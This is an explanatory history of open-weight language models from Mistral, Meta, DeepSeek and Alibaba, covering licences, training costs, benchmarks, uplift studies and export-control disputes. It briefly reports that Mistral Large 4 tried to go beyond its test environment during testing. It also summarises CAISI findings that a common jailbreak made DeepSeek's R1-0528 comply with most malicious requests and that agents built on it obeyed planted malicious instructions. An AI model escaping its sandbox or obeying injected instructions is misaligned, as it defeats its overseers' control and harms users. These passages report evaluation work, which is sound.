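| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Download, Apache 2.0 |
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Download, Apache 2.0 |
| December 2023 | Mistral Medium | API only |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | API, or private installation under contract |
| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | Download for research; paid for business |
| May 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | API, or private installation under contract |
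| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Download, Apache 2.0 |
| March 2026 | Mistral Small 4 | Download, Apache 2.0 |
| April 2026 | Mistral Medium 3.5 | Download, modified MIT licence |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | API first; download three weeks later, paid licence for hosts |

Mistral went back to a fully permissive licence for Large 3, its biggest model. It trained the model on 3,000 Nvidia chips and called it one of the best permissive open-weight models in the world. Large 3 had 675 billion parameters, so few users could run it themselves. The European Open Source AI Index, which records how open models are, found the weights freely available but no information about the training data. By then several Chinese developers were giving away strong models, and a research-only licence would have made Mistral's model harder to choose. Mistral did not say whether that was why it changed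 the terms.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral presented Large 4, nicknamed "Le Chonk", at an event in Abu Dhabi on 6 October 2026. MGX, a state-backed investment company in the city, had already joined Mistral in a plan for a large data-centre campus near Paris. Customers could use a preview of the model through the API for a little over €2 per million output tokens. Mistral promised to publish the weights on 27 October, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*.

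news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reported that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October, two days after the announced date. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses some 52 billion for each token. Anyone may modify it and use it commercially, but a company needs a paid licence from Mistral to offer it to others as a service. TII had put much the same restriction on Falcon-180B three years earlier. Mistral's reason is easier to see, because it sells access to the model and a cheaper host could take its customers.

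Mistral said it would let security experts and government authorities test a version with fewer restrictions during the three weeks between the preview and the public release of the weights. It had released Mistral 7B without any such step. Pierre Stock, the company's vice-president of science, told Reuters that Large 4 had tried to go beyond its test environment, and that the company had expected this and was able to prevent it. Mensch dismissed American executives' warnings about existential danger as self-serving.

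Mistral says that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest rate it has measured among open models. It also advertises the model for defensive security work, and Gerke reports in *Large 4* that the model should refuse security tasks far less often than closed models. Both claims can be true if the model can tell attackers from defenders, but either may ask the same question about a software flaw. Mistral acknowledges that Large 4 could make real attacks easier. The refusal rate applies only to the model as Mistral published it, before any fine-tuning.

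Mistral's performance claims need similar care. Mensch said at the launch that Large 4 was above Chinese models "on certain aspects, including cyber". In a timed hacking contest that Mistral ran, Large 4 solved 18 of 19 tasks and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, solved 16. Mistral's own documentation ranks Large 4 first among Western open-weight models on the broader Artificial Analysis index, but behind the Chinese ones. Mistral had begun selling access to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 alongside its own models in August.

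The AI Act's exemption, which Mistral's supporters had wanted, may not apply to Large 4. It excludes models with systemic risk, and models trained with a very large amount of computing are presumed to carry that risk. Mistral does not state in its documents how it classifies Large 4. A licence that makes hosts pay may also not count as free under the Act.

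## Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024

On 23 July 2024, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which had 405 billion parameters, nearly six times as many as the largest Llama 2. Meta also updated the Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that it had released in April. In its announcement, *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), the company called the 405B model "the first frontier-level open source AI model".

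The licence still fell short of the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, but the claim about the frontier was reasonable. Until then, the best open-weight models had matched closed models that were about a generation old. Llama 2 roughly equalled GPT-3.5 on academic knowledge, four months after OpenAI had replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. Llama 3.1 405B scored about as well as GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June. In *Introducing Llama 3.1*, Willison also judged it competitive with both.

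*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens of text, about eight times as many as for Llama 2. Training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, almost 50 times as many as for the largest Llama 2 and ten times as many as for TII's Falcon-180B. This was also nearly four times the 10²⁵ FLOPs above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk. Meta used more than 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It chose not to use a mixture of experts because it wanted training to be stable.

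### The benchmark results

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 87.3 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 73.3 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.1 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 73.8 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 89.0 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 88.6 | 85.6 | 88.0 |
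| Nexus (using software tools) | 58.7 | 56.1 | 45.7 |

Meta's main comparison covered 16 tests. Llama 3.1 405B beat GPT-4o on nine of them, and it beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on eight of the 15 that had a Claude score. Some of these leads were tiny. On one test of reading long documents, Llama scored 95.2 and both rivals scored 90.5, but Meta's margin of error implies that the test had only 21 questions, so Llama led by one correct answer.

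Meta also paid people to compare the models' answers to about 7,000 prompts. They rated Llama roughly equal to an earlier version of GPT-4, with mixed results against the two newer models. Raters preferred Llama to Claude on English prompts, but preferred Claude on coding and reasoning.

Meta was fairly generous to its rivals. Where it could, it ran their models itself, then used the better of its own result and the published one. But the main table leaves out Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the strongest closed models of the time. It also compares the models only on text. Unlike GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 could not interpret images, so Meta dropped questions with pictures when it tested the models on school and university entrance exams.

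Some test questions had also leaked into the training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* estimated the effect by looking for eight-token sequences that appeared in both. It classed 85% of HellaSwag, a common-sense test, as contaminated and estimated that this had raised the base model's score by 14.3 points. The overlap for MMLU and HumanEval was so high that the method gave no usable estimate. Outsiders could not repeat the check on Llama or its closed rivals because none of the developers published their training data.

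### Who could run it

The rule of parameters multiplied by bytes gives the memory needed for the weights:

- at 16 bits: 405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 GB
- at 8 bits: 405 billion × 1 byte = 405 GB

A standard AI server has eight H100 chips with 80 GB of memory each, 640 GB in total. The 16-bit model does not fit on one server, so Meta ran it on 16 chips in two linked servers. The 8-bit model needs somewhat more than 405 GB because Meta kept parts of it at 16 bits, but it fits on one server with room left for users' inputs. Meta found that a simple 8-bit conversion did well on benchmarks but occasionally produced corrupted answers, which it fixed with further adjustments.

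A server like this cost several hundred thousand dollars, so a company or a well-equipped university could run the model but a hobbyist could not. Willison had run a 70-billion-parameter model on a laptop with 64 GB of memory, but most people who wanted to use the largest Llama would have to do so on someone else's machines.

### Zuckerberg's letter

On the day of the release, Zuckerberg published a letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which began by comparing AI to Linux. In the early days of high-performance computing, large companies each sold their own closed version of the Unix operating system. Developers first adopted Linux because it was cheap and they could modify it, and later because the work of so many contributors had made it more advanced and more secure. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop in the same way, and predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced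 in the industry from 2025.

The analogy with Linux is imperfect. Thousands of programmers contribute improvements that go into the next version of Linux. Outsiders can fine-tune Llama or write faster programs to run it, but only Meta could train the next Llama, at a cost few others could pay. Linux can survive the loss of any one of the many companies that fund it, but Llama depended on Meta's willingness to keep publishing weights, which Meta later qualified.

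Zuckerberg gave developers mostly practical reasons to use open weights. They could adapt a model to their needs, keep sensitive data on their own machines and avoid depending on a supplier that might change its prices or terms. He estimated that running Llama 3.1 405B would cost about half as much as using GPT-4o. The estimate assumes a customer with enough work to keep expensive machines busy.

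Meta's own reason was similar. Zuckerberg complained that Apple's fees and rules had limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor for AI in the same way. He also repeated his 2023 argument to investors that Meta would gain if the industry standardised on its tools. As a precedent, he wrote that suppliers had standardised on Meta's published data-centre designs, which had saved the company billions of dollars.

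He then argued that giving the model away did not undercut Meta's revenue, since Meta, unlike OpenAI or Anthropic, did not make its living by selling access to models. He also thought Meta gave up little advantage, because rivals would soon have something as good. The revenue argument is largely convincing, as nearly all of Meta's income came from advertising. However, a court filing made public in March 2025, in a copyright suit brought by authors, showed that Meta took a share of the revenue of some companies that hosted Llama. The argument also doesn't show that Meta would always publish its models, since the same reasoning would favor withholding them if they became valuable enough to sell. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) gave the doubters' view that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field with a free model.

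On safety, Zuckerberg separated accidental harm from deliberate misuse. He thought open models would cause fewer accidents because more people could inspect them. He wanted to judge misuse risk by whether a model helped people do more harm than they could with a search engine. He conceded that individuals might one day use AI to invent new kinds of harm, but argued that governments and large institutions could keep them in check because they would have the same models and far more computing power. He compared this to the way Meta's own systems caught abusers on its social networks.

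This depends on defence benefiting from scale. With more computing power, a company may be able to find and block spam faster than spammers can write it, but a government cannot as easily undo the release of a pathogen. An individual attacker needs only one success.

Zuckerberg thought that closing American models would not keep them from China. He wrote that Chinese spies were skilled, most technology companies had weak security, and a model fits on a thumb drive. He concluded that closed models would reach a few large companies and America's adversaries, while start-ups and universities went without. He was right about the size, since even the 16-bit version of the new Llama would fit on a one-terabyte drive. But stealing a model is harder than downloading one, and Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed case of such theft. The argument supports publication only if theft is nearly certain,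 or if the benefits to everyone else outweigh giving a rival state the model for free.

### Meta's tests for uplift

Before the release, Meta tested whether the model gave attackers more help than the internet already did, which is known as uplift. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the hacking study, which used 62 volunteers from Meta's staff, half of them security experts and half technical workers without that experience. Each spent an hour on a simulated break-in with internet access, then an hour on a different one of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed, such as finding a weakness and exploiting it.

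| | Phases completed with Llama | Time per phase with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 22% more | 9 min 12 s less |
| Experts | 6% fewer | 1 min 44 s less |

Neither change in phases completed was statistically significant, and no novice finished every phase. But Wan and colleagues acknowledged that results varied so much between people that their study could detect only large effects, so it may have missed a smaller one. A 22% gain for novices, if real, would matter to anyone worried about unskilled criminals. The design may have exaggerated the gain, because everyone did the task without Llama first and could have learned from it. It may also have hidden a gain, because some volunteers ran short of time in the second hour and some were reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers.

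Meta also had the two larger Llama models try, without human help, to break into a Windows machine with known weaknesses. Over 85 runs, they found open ports efficiently but failed every time they tried to exploit a weakness. To test phishing, Meta had a version of Llama without refusal training try to trick victims played by another language model. Human graders rated its persuasiveness 2.62 out of 5, below GPT-4 Turbo's 2.90. They graded only ten conversations per model, and simulated victims may not behave like people.

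In the tests for chemical and biological weapons, teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious attack. Some teams had no scientific training and others had a moderate amount. The control teams had only the internet, while the rest also had Llama with web search, calculation tools and a library of hundreds of relevant papers. Experts then scored each plan for accuracy, detail, secrecy and likely success at every stage from obtaining the material to delivering it. Meta reported no significant uplift from Llama and concluded that the release carried a low risk of contributing to such attacks.

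Meta said it had checked that its sample was large enough, but it did not publish the number of teams or the size of any difference between them, so readers cannot tell how large an effect the study could have missed. OpenAI published more in January 2024 about its test of GPT-4 on biological planning with 100 people. It reported that experts with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher out of 10 for accuracy and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both companies tested only planning, so neither study shows whether a model would help someone succeed in a laboratory.

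Meta tested the model's hacking ability without fine-tuning it for hacking or giving it the elaborate software that helps a model plan and use tools. Wan and colleagues noted that people who added these might get better results. This objection applies especially to a downloadable model, because anyone with the weights could add them at any time after the release. However, a skilled attacker who did this would soon have had stronger models to start from.

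### Permission to train on the outputs

For Llama 3.1, Meta dropped Llama 2's ban on using model outputs to improve other language models. Developers could now use the 405-billion-parameter model to write training examples for any model. If they released a model trained this way, they had to begin its name with "Llama" and display the words "Built with Llama". Meta kept the exclusion of companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

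Few people could run the 405B model, but the license change made it useful for training smaller ones. A company could rent machines for a few days, train a small model on the large model's outputs, and then run the small one cheaply. Meta itself used the 405B model to improve the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions. OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, while Meta's license now gave developers clear permission to train on the outputs of a strong model.

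Open weights also make better distillation possible. In September 2024 Arcee AI, an American start-up, released Llama-3.1-SuperNova-Lite, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to reproduce the 405B model's probabilities for each next token. Those probabilities contain much more information than the text alone. An API provider can hide most of them, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, but anyone running Llama could record all 128,000 for each token.

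### Hosting and rivals

More than 25 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, supported the new models from the first day. For most users, Llama 3.1 405B therefore worked much like a closed model, with their requests going to a cloud company. Unlike with a closed model, they could switch hosts without changing models, and no single company could retire it for everyone. Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B* packaged the weights into files that people with enough memory could run on ordinary operating systems.

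Meta counted more than 300 million downloads of all Llama versions by the release and close to 350 million by the end of August. These totals combine every model size and include repeated and automatic downloads, so they provide little information about the largest model.

The model did not stay at the frontier for long. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which worked through problems at length before answering and did far better on difficult maths and science. Llama 3.1 405B led open-weight models for a few months. In December Meta released the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which scored 77.0 on MATH against the larger model's 73.8, though it was weaker on academic knowledge. On 26 December the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which beat Llama 3.1 405B in most of the test results DeepSeek published.

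### Llama and the military

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted an earlier 13-billion-parameter Llama model for military use. In a June 2024 paper, six researchers from three institutions, two of which were under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, described ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and helping commanders make decisions. They reported that it outperformed some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had defined performance. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities. It also found a paper by researchers at a Chinese state aircraft company who had used Llama 2 in work on jamming electronic systems.

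Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its acceptable-use policy. Joelle Pineau, who led its AI research, doubted that the project had achieved much, because the researchers had fine-tuned the model on only 100,000 records of military dialogue. Her doubt about the model's ability was reasonable, since a 13-billion-parameter model was far from the frontier by 2024. The case still showed that the ban on military use could not stop an army in a country where Meta had no practical way to enforce it, but not how much a more capable Llama would add to what China's own developers could supply.

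Three days after the report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US government agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. This required an exception to the same policy, which banned all military use. Meta had probably been negotiating with the contractors since before the report, although the timing suggests a response to Reuters. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that American open models should become the world standard and that using them was in the interest of the United States and its allies.

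## DeepSeek-V3 and R1 and the market shock of January 2025

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, in 2023. He also ran High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their sale to China. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek's research, so DeepSeek had no outside investors pressing it for revenue. Its cheap API set off a price war among Chinese developers in 2024, but few people outside the industry had heard of the company before January 2025.

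In July 2024 Liang told the Chinese business site 36Kr why DeepSeek published its models. He argued that secrecy gives only a temporary lead when a technology is changing fast, and pointed out that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was what its staff had learned, which rivals could not get by downloading its models. He described publishing as more a cultural act than a commercial one, and said it earned respect and attracted good researchers. He also said the company would not switch to closed models. Al Bannai had given similar reasons for releasing Falcon.

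### How DeepSeek trained V3 cheaply

DeepSeek published the weights of V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, on 26 December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training it took 2.788 million chip-hours, far fewer than other models of similar ability needed.

The main saving came from the mixture-of-experts design. Many of V3's layers contain a large number of small networks called experts. For each token, the model scores the experts and uses only the highest-scoring ones, along with shared experts that process every token, so V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for any one token. During training, the model can keep choosing the same few experts, which leaves the others learning little and the chips that hold them idle. To prevent this, DeepSeek monitored the load on each expert and, after every training step, made overloaded experts slightly less likely to be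 chosen and underloaded ones slightly more likely.

A common rule of thumb shows how much arithmetic this saves:

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

- Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵
- DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

V3 therefore needed less than a tenth of the computation that Meta's model did, although it had more parameters and trained on nearly as much text.

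DeepSeek also did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, where most developers used 16 bits. They take up less memory and let a chip do more operations per second, but rounding errors can build up and spoil the training. DeepSeek kept some calculations at higher precision to prevent this, and believed it was the first to show that the method worked for a model this large.

The third problem was communication between chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia had made the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links between chips, to comply with US export rules. A mixture-of-experts model spread over many chips has to send tokens between them constantly. DeepSeek's engineers scheduled the work so that the chips kept calculating while the data travelled.

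| Stage of V3's training | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of input it could handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, since DeepSeek did not rent the chips by the hour. The total covers only V3's final training. DeepSeek said in the same paragraph that it left out earlier research and trial runs. The total also excludes salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and the computing needed to serve users.

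Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 405B lists 30.84 million GPU hours on H100s for training, about 11 times V3's total. Llama's training also took roughly 11 times as much arithmetic. This suggests that mixture of experts accounts for most of the saving, and that V3's other improvements mainly made up for its slower chips and the extra traffic between chips that mixture of experts creates.

### How R1 learned to reason

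DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Like OpenAI's o1, it works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek published how it trained R1 and let users read the model's full reasoning, neither of which OpenAI had done for o1.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account published in *Nature* that September, describes a first experiment called R1-Zero. The researchers trained V3's base model, which had no fine-tuning, by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for good results and adjusts its weights to make them more likely. The program checked only whether the final answer was right and in the required format, and nobody showed the model how to reason.

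For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the program compared each answer's reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point, while the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This avoids the need for the second large model that an older method used to judge the answers.

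R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and start again, often after the word "wait". Its answers also mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read.

For R1 itself, DeepSeek therefore added more stages. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning and repeated the reinforcement learning, this time with a reward for staying in one language. It then used the resulting model to write new solutions and kept the correct ones. It combined these with some general writing and question-answering examples to make a set of about 800,000 for further fine-tuning. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

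| Test | V3 | R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school competition maths) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| Aider (editing code) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

These scores come from the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek took the o1 figures from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble using o1 from China. R1 matched o1 on maths and programming contests, where a program can check the answer, but was clearly behind on factual questions.

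The supplement also gives the cost of R1. R1-Zero ran on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80. With the computing used to create the fine-tuning data, this came to 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. That is the cost of turning V3's base model into R1. Adding V3's training brings the total to about $5.9 million, which still excludes the trial runs, done on a smaller model and other chips. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained this correctly, but its subheading gave $300,000 as the price of the whole model.

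### Distilled models and licences

R1 was as large as V3, so few people could run it. DeepSeek therefore also fine-tuned six existing open-weight models on the 800,000 examples and published them. Four came from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and two from Meta's Llama, with 8 and 70 billion. The smaller ones ran on an ordinary laptop. Meta's licence required the names of such models to begin with "Llama", but DeepSeek called its versions DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama.

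R1 had a more permissive licence than V3. DeepSeek had released V3's code under the MIT licence but its weights under DeepSeek's own licence. That licence allowed commercial use but banned illegal and hazardous uses, and it required anyone who published a modified version to pass the bans on, as BLOOM's licence did. R1's weights carried the MIT licence from the first day. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) told users to "distill & commercialize freely" and changed its API terms so that customers could train other models on R1's outputs. OpenAI still banned customers from using its models' outputs to train competing models.

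On 24 March, DeepSeek published an updated version of V3, V3-0324, under the MIT license. Willison noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-0324* that within hours a developer had compressed the weights to 352 GB and was running the model at over 20 tokens a second on a $9,499 Mac with 512 GB of memory. V3 could run this fast because of its mixture-of-experts design.

### The shock of 27 January

DeepSeek launched its phone app on 15 January. By Monday 27 January the app had passed ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's US store. That day Nvidia's shares fell 17%, reducing its market value by about $590 billion, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered on a US exchange. Shares in the chip designer Broadcom fell by a similar percentage, and the Nasdaq index fell about 3%.

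Most commentators thought investors had concluded that if a Chinese start-up could train a leading model for under $6 million, developers would need far fewer chips. Apple and Meta, which would gain from cheaper AI, both rose that day, which fits this explanation. But DeepSeek had published the cost of V3 a month earlier and R1 a week earlier, and neither had caused a crash. The app's climb over the weekend brought the news to people who did not read technical reports. Investors also shared a long essay that weekend by Jeffrey Emanuel, a former investment analyst, who argued that Nvidia's shares were overpriced, partly because of DeepSeek's efficiency.

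Others blamed tariffs, suggesting that traders had expected Donald Trump's threat that evening to impose them on Taiwanese chips. But he spoke after the market closed, and Apple, whose chips also come from Taiwan, had risen. Nvidia's high share price probably made the fall worse, since it reflected expectations of years of rapid growth and even modest doubts about that growth could lower it sharply. The shares rose about 9% the next day.

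Investors who sold because of the $5.6 million figure had misread it. Many reports gave it as the cost of R1, although DeepSeek had published no cost for R1 in January. The reports also compared it with the sums American companies planned to spend on data centres, such as the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate project on 21 January. But companies use data centres to serve users and run thousands of experiments as well as to train the final model. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek never confirmed that, and some of the machines may have been used for the hedge fund's own work.

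Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that training his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, not billions. He thought V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. The cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold a year, so he considered V3 roughly what one should have expected. Amodei was writing as a competitor of DeepSeek, but his point about the trend did not depend on DeepSeek's figures being false.

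It was also doubtful that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, cited the Jevons paradox, the idea that people may use more of a resource in total when it becomes cheaper. Reasoning models were likely to add to demand, because R1 writes thousands of tokens to answer a hard question and so needs far more computing per answer than V3. Microsoft and Meta kept to their spending plans that week, and by June Nvidia's shares had passed their January peak. Investors had more reason to worry about companies that sold access to models, since anyone could now host a model close to o1 and charge less. Meta reportedly set up teams to study DeepSeek's methods, and OpenAI's Sam Altman conceded that his company had been on the wrong side of history about open models.

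### Bans on the app

DeepSeek's app stored users' data in China, and governments soon restricted it. On 30 January, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company said European law did not apply to it. Taiwan, Australia and Texas banned the app from government devices within the next week. South Korea halted new downloads in February and allowed them again in April, after the company changed its privacy practices. In late January, the security firm Wiz also found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats.

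These measures did not stop anyone from using R1's weights. A company that ran them on its own machines sent no data to China. Microsoft and Amazon offered R1 to their cloud customers before the end of January. The American search company Perplexity fine-tuned R1 to answer questions that DeepSeek had trained it to avoid, such as those about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, and published the modified model. Josh Hawley, one of the two senators who had questioned Meta about LLaMA, introduced a bill that would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Critics pointed out that the ban could cover downloading a model. Congress did not pass the bill.

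### OpenAI's complaint about distillation

On 29 January OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation from its models and suspected DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's researchers had seen people they believed were linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API the previous autumn. OpenAI did not publish its evidence. Many people remarked that OpenAI had trained its own models on other people's writing without asking.

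There are reasons to think DeepSeek had learned something from OpenAI's models. V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. DeepSeek acknowledged in the supplement to the *Nature* paper that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denied including this material deliberately. It also told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's examples of reasoning.

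Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested DeepSeek's recipe worked well enough without OpenAI's data. OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning also made it hard to copy in full. These arguments concern R1's reasoning and do not show where all of V3's training data came from. DeepSeek did not publish that data, and Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company zero for disclosing how it acquired the data.

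### The American government's evaluation

On 30 September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, published an evaluation of R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them on 19 benchmarks with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

CAISI found that the best American model did better than V3.1 on almost every test. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. GPT-5-mini did about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Software agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted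 in the material they worked on. DeepSeek's models also repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Two months earlier, Trump's AI plan had asked for evaluations of Chinese models, so the officials overseeing the agency wanted a particular answer. Eric Hartford, a developer known for modifying open models, objected that CAISI had found no hidden code or data theft in the weights but still described them as a security threat.

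CAISI's figures are more useful than its press release. CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights without the filters that DeepSeek uses on its own service, so the jailbreak result applies to a business that hosts the model without adding protection. DeepSeek had published a similar finding two weeks earlier, when Guo and colleagues rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and higher when combined with the company's own risk controls. They also warned that R1's better reasoning made harmful plans more workable. CAISI's cost comparison is weaker, because it used one set of prices and anyone with the open weights can look for a cheaper host.

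### The dispute over export controls

The United States had restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and extended the controls to the H800 a year later. Opponents of the controls cited DeepSeek as evidence that the policy had failed, or had even forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Nvidia, which wanted to sell more chips in China, said DeepSeek's work complied fully with the rules. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, claimed that DeepSeek secretly had about 50,000 H100s, but gave no evidence.

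Amodei drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if efficiency was improving everywhere, a country with more chips would still build better models, so the controls mattered more than before. Liang had made a similar point in 2024, when he told 36Kr that DeepSeek's problem had been the ban on advanced chips, never money. The H800s also date from before the rule that banned them, so V3 offers little evidence of how well a tighter rule would work. The US government changed the rules again in 2025, restricting the weaker H20 chip in April and allowing its sale in July.

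By autumn 2026 the evidence was still mixed. According to Taiwan's United Daily News, DeepSeek published the software it uses to run models on Huawei's Ascend chips and reported that the chips already handled large-scale user traffic for V4.1-Flash. That report covered running the model, not training it. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* reported that DeepSeek's service went down for about five hours in October and that some experts blamed a shortage of computing power.

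### V4 and after

DeepSeek has kept publishing its main models.

| Date | Model | Terms for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | V3 | DeepSeek's own licence |
| January 2025 | R1 | MIT |
| March 2025 | V3-0324 | MIT |
| May 2025 | R1-0528 | MIT |
| August 2025 | V3.1 | MIT |
| December 2025 | V3.2 | MIT |
| April 2026 | V4 preview | MIT |
| September 2026 | V4.1-Flash | MIT |

In August 2026, DeepSeek announced the final version of V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, for its app and API, but gave no terms for its weights. It soon withdrew that version. DeepSeek (2026) explained that V4.1-Flash was better and cheaper and would answer all API requests for V4-Pro from 14 September until V4.1-Pro was ready. Customers who had built products on V4-Pro got a different model under the same name, but anyone who had downloaded the earlier preview could keep running it.

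V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion of them for each input token and 16 billion for each output token. Its off-peak price was $0.60 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*), compared with $2.19 for R1 at its launch. This time the loss fell on Chinese companies that sold competing models, with shares in Alibaba, Z.ai and MiniMax falling sharply in Hong Kong.

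DeepSeek updated the model on 17 October. The new version scored 45 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware warned in *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* that the new version often invents answers when it lacks the facts. In November a Russian cloud provider began selling access to the model from servers in Russia, CNews reported.

Liang gave his reasons for openness when his hedge fund was funding DeepSeek. The company has since raised about 100 billion yuan (roughly $14 billion) and plans to sell shares to the public, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026). New shareholders may care less than he does about publishing as a cultural act, especially if other hosts offer DeepSeek's models for less than its own API does.

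## Qwen, Kimi and the Chinese lead in open weights

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company, began publishing model weights in August 2023 with Qwen-7B, about two weeks after Llama 2 and more than a year before DeepSeek's V3. The licence was similar to Llama 2's. Businesses could use the model for free, but companies with more than 100 million monthly users needed Alibaba's permission (Meta's threshold was 700 million), and nobody could use the model's outputs to improve a rival language model.

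Alibaba published more sizes with later generations and gradually moved them to Apache 2.0.

| Date | Family | Sizes published (billions of parameters) | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–November 2023 | Qwen | 1.8, 7, 14, 72 | Alibaba's own; the smallest for research only |
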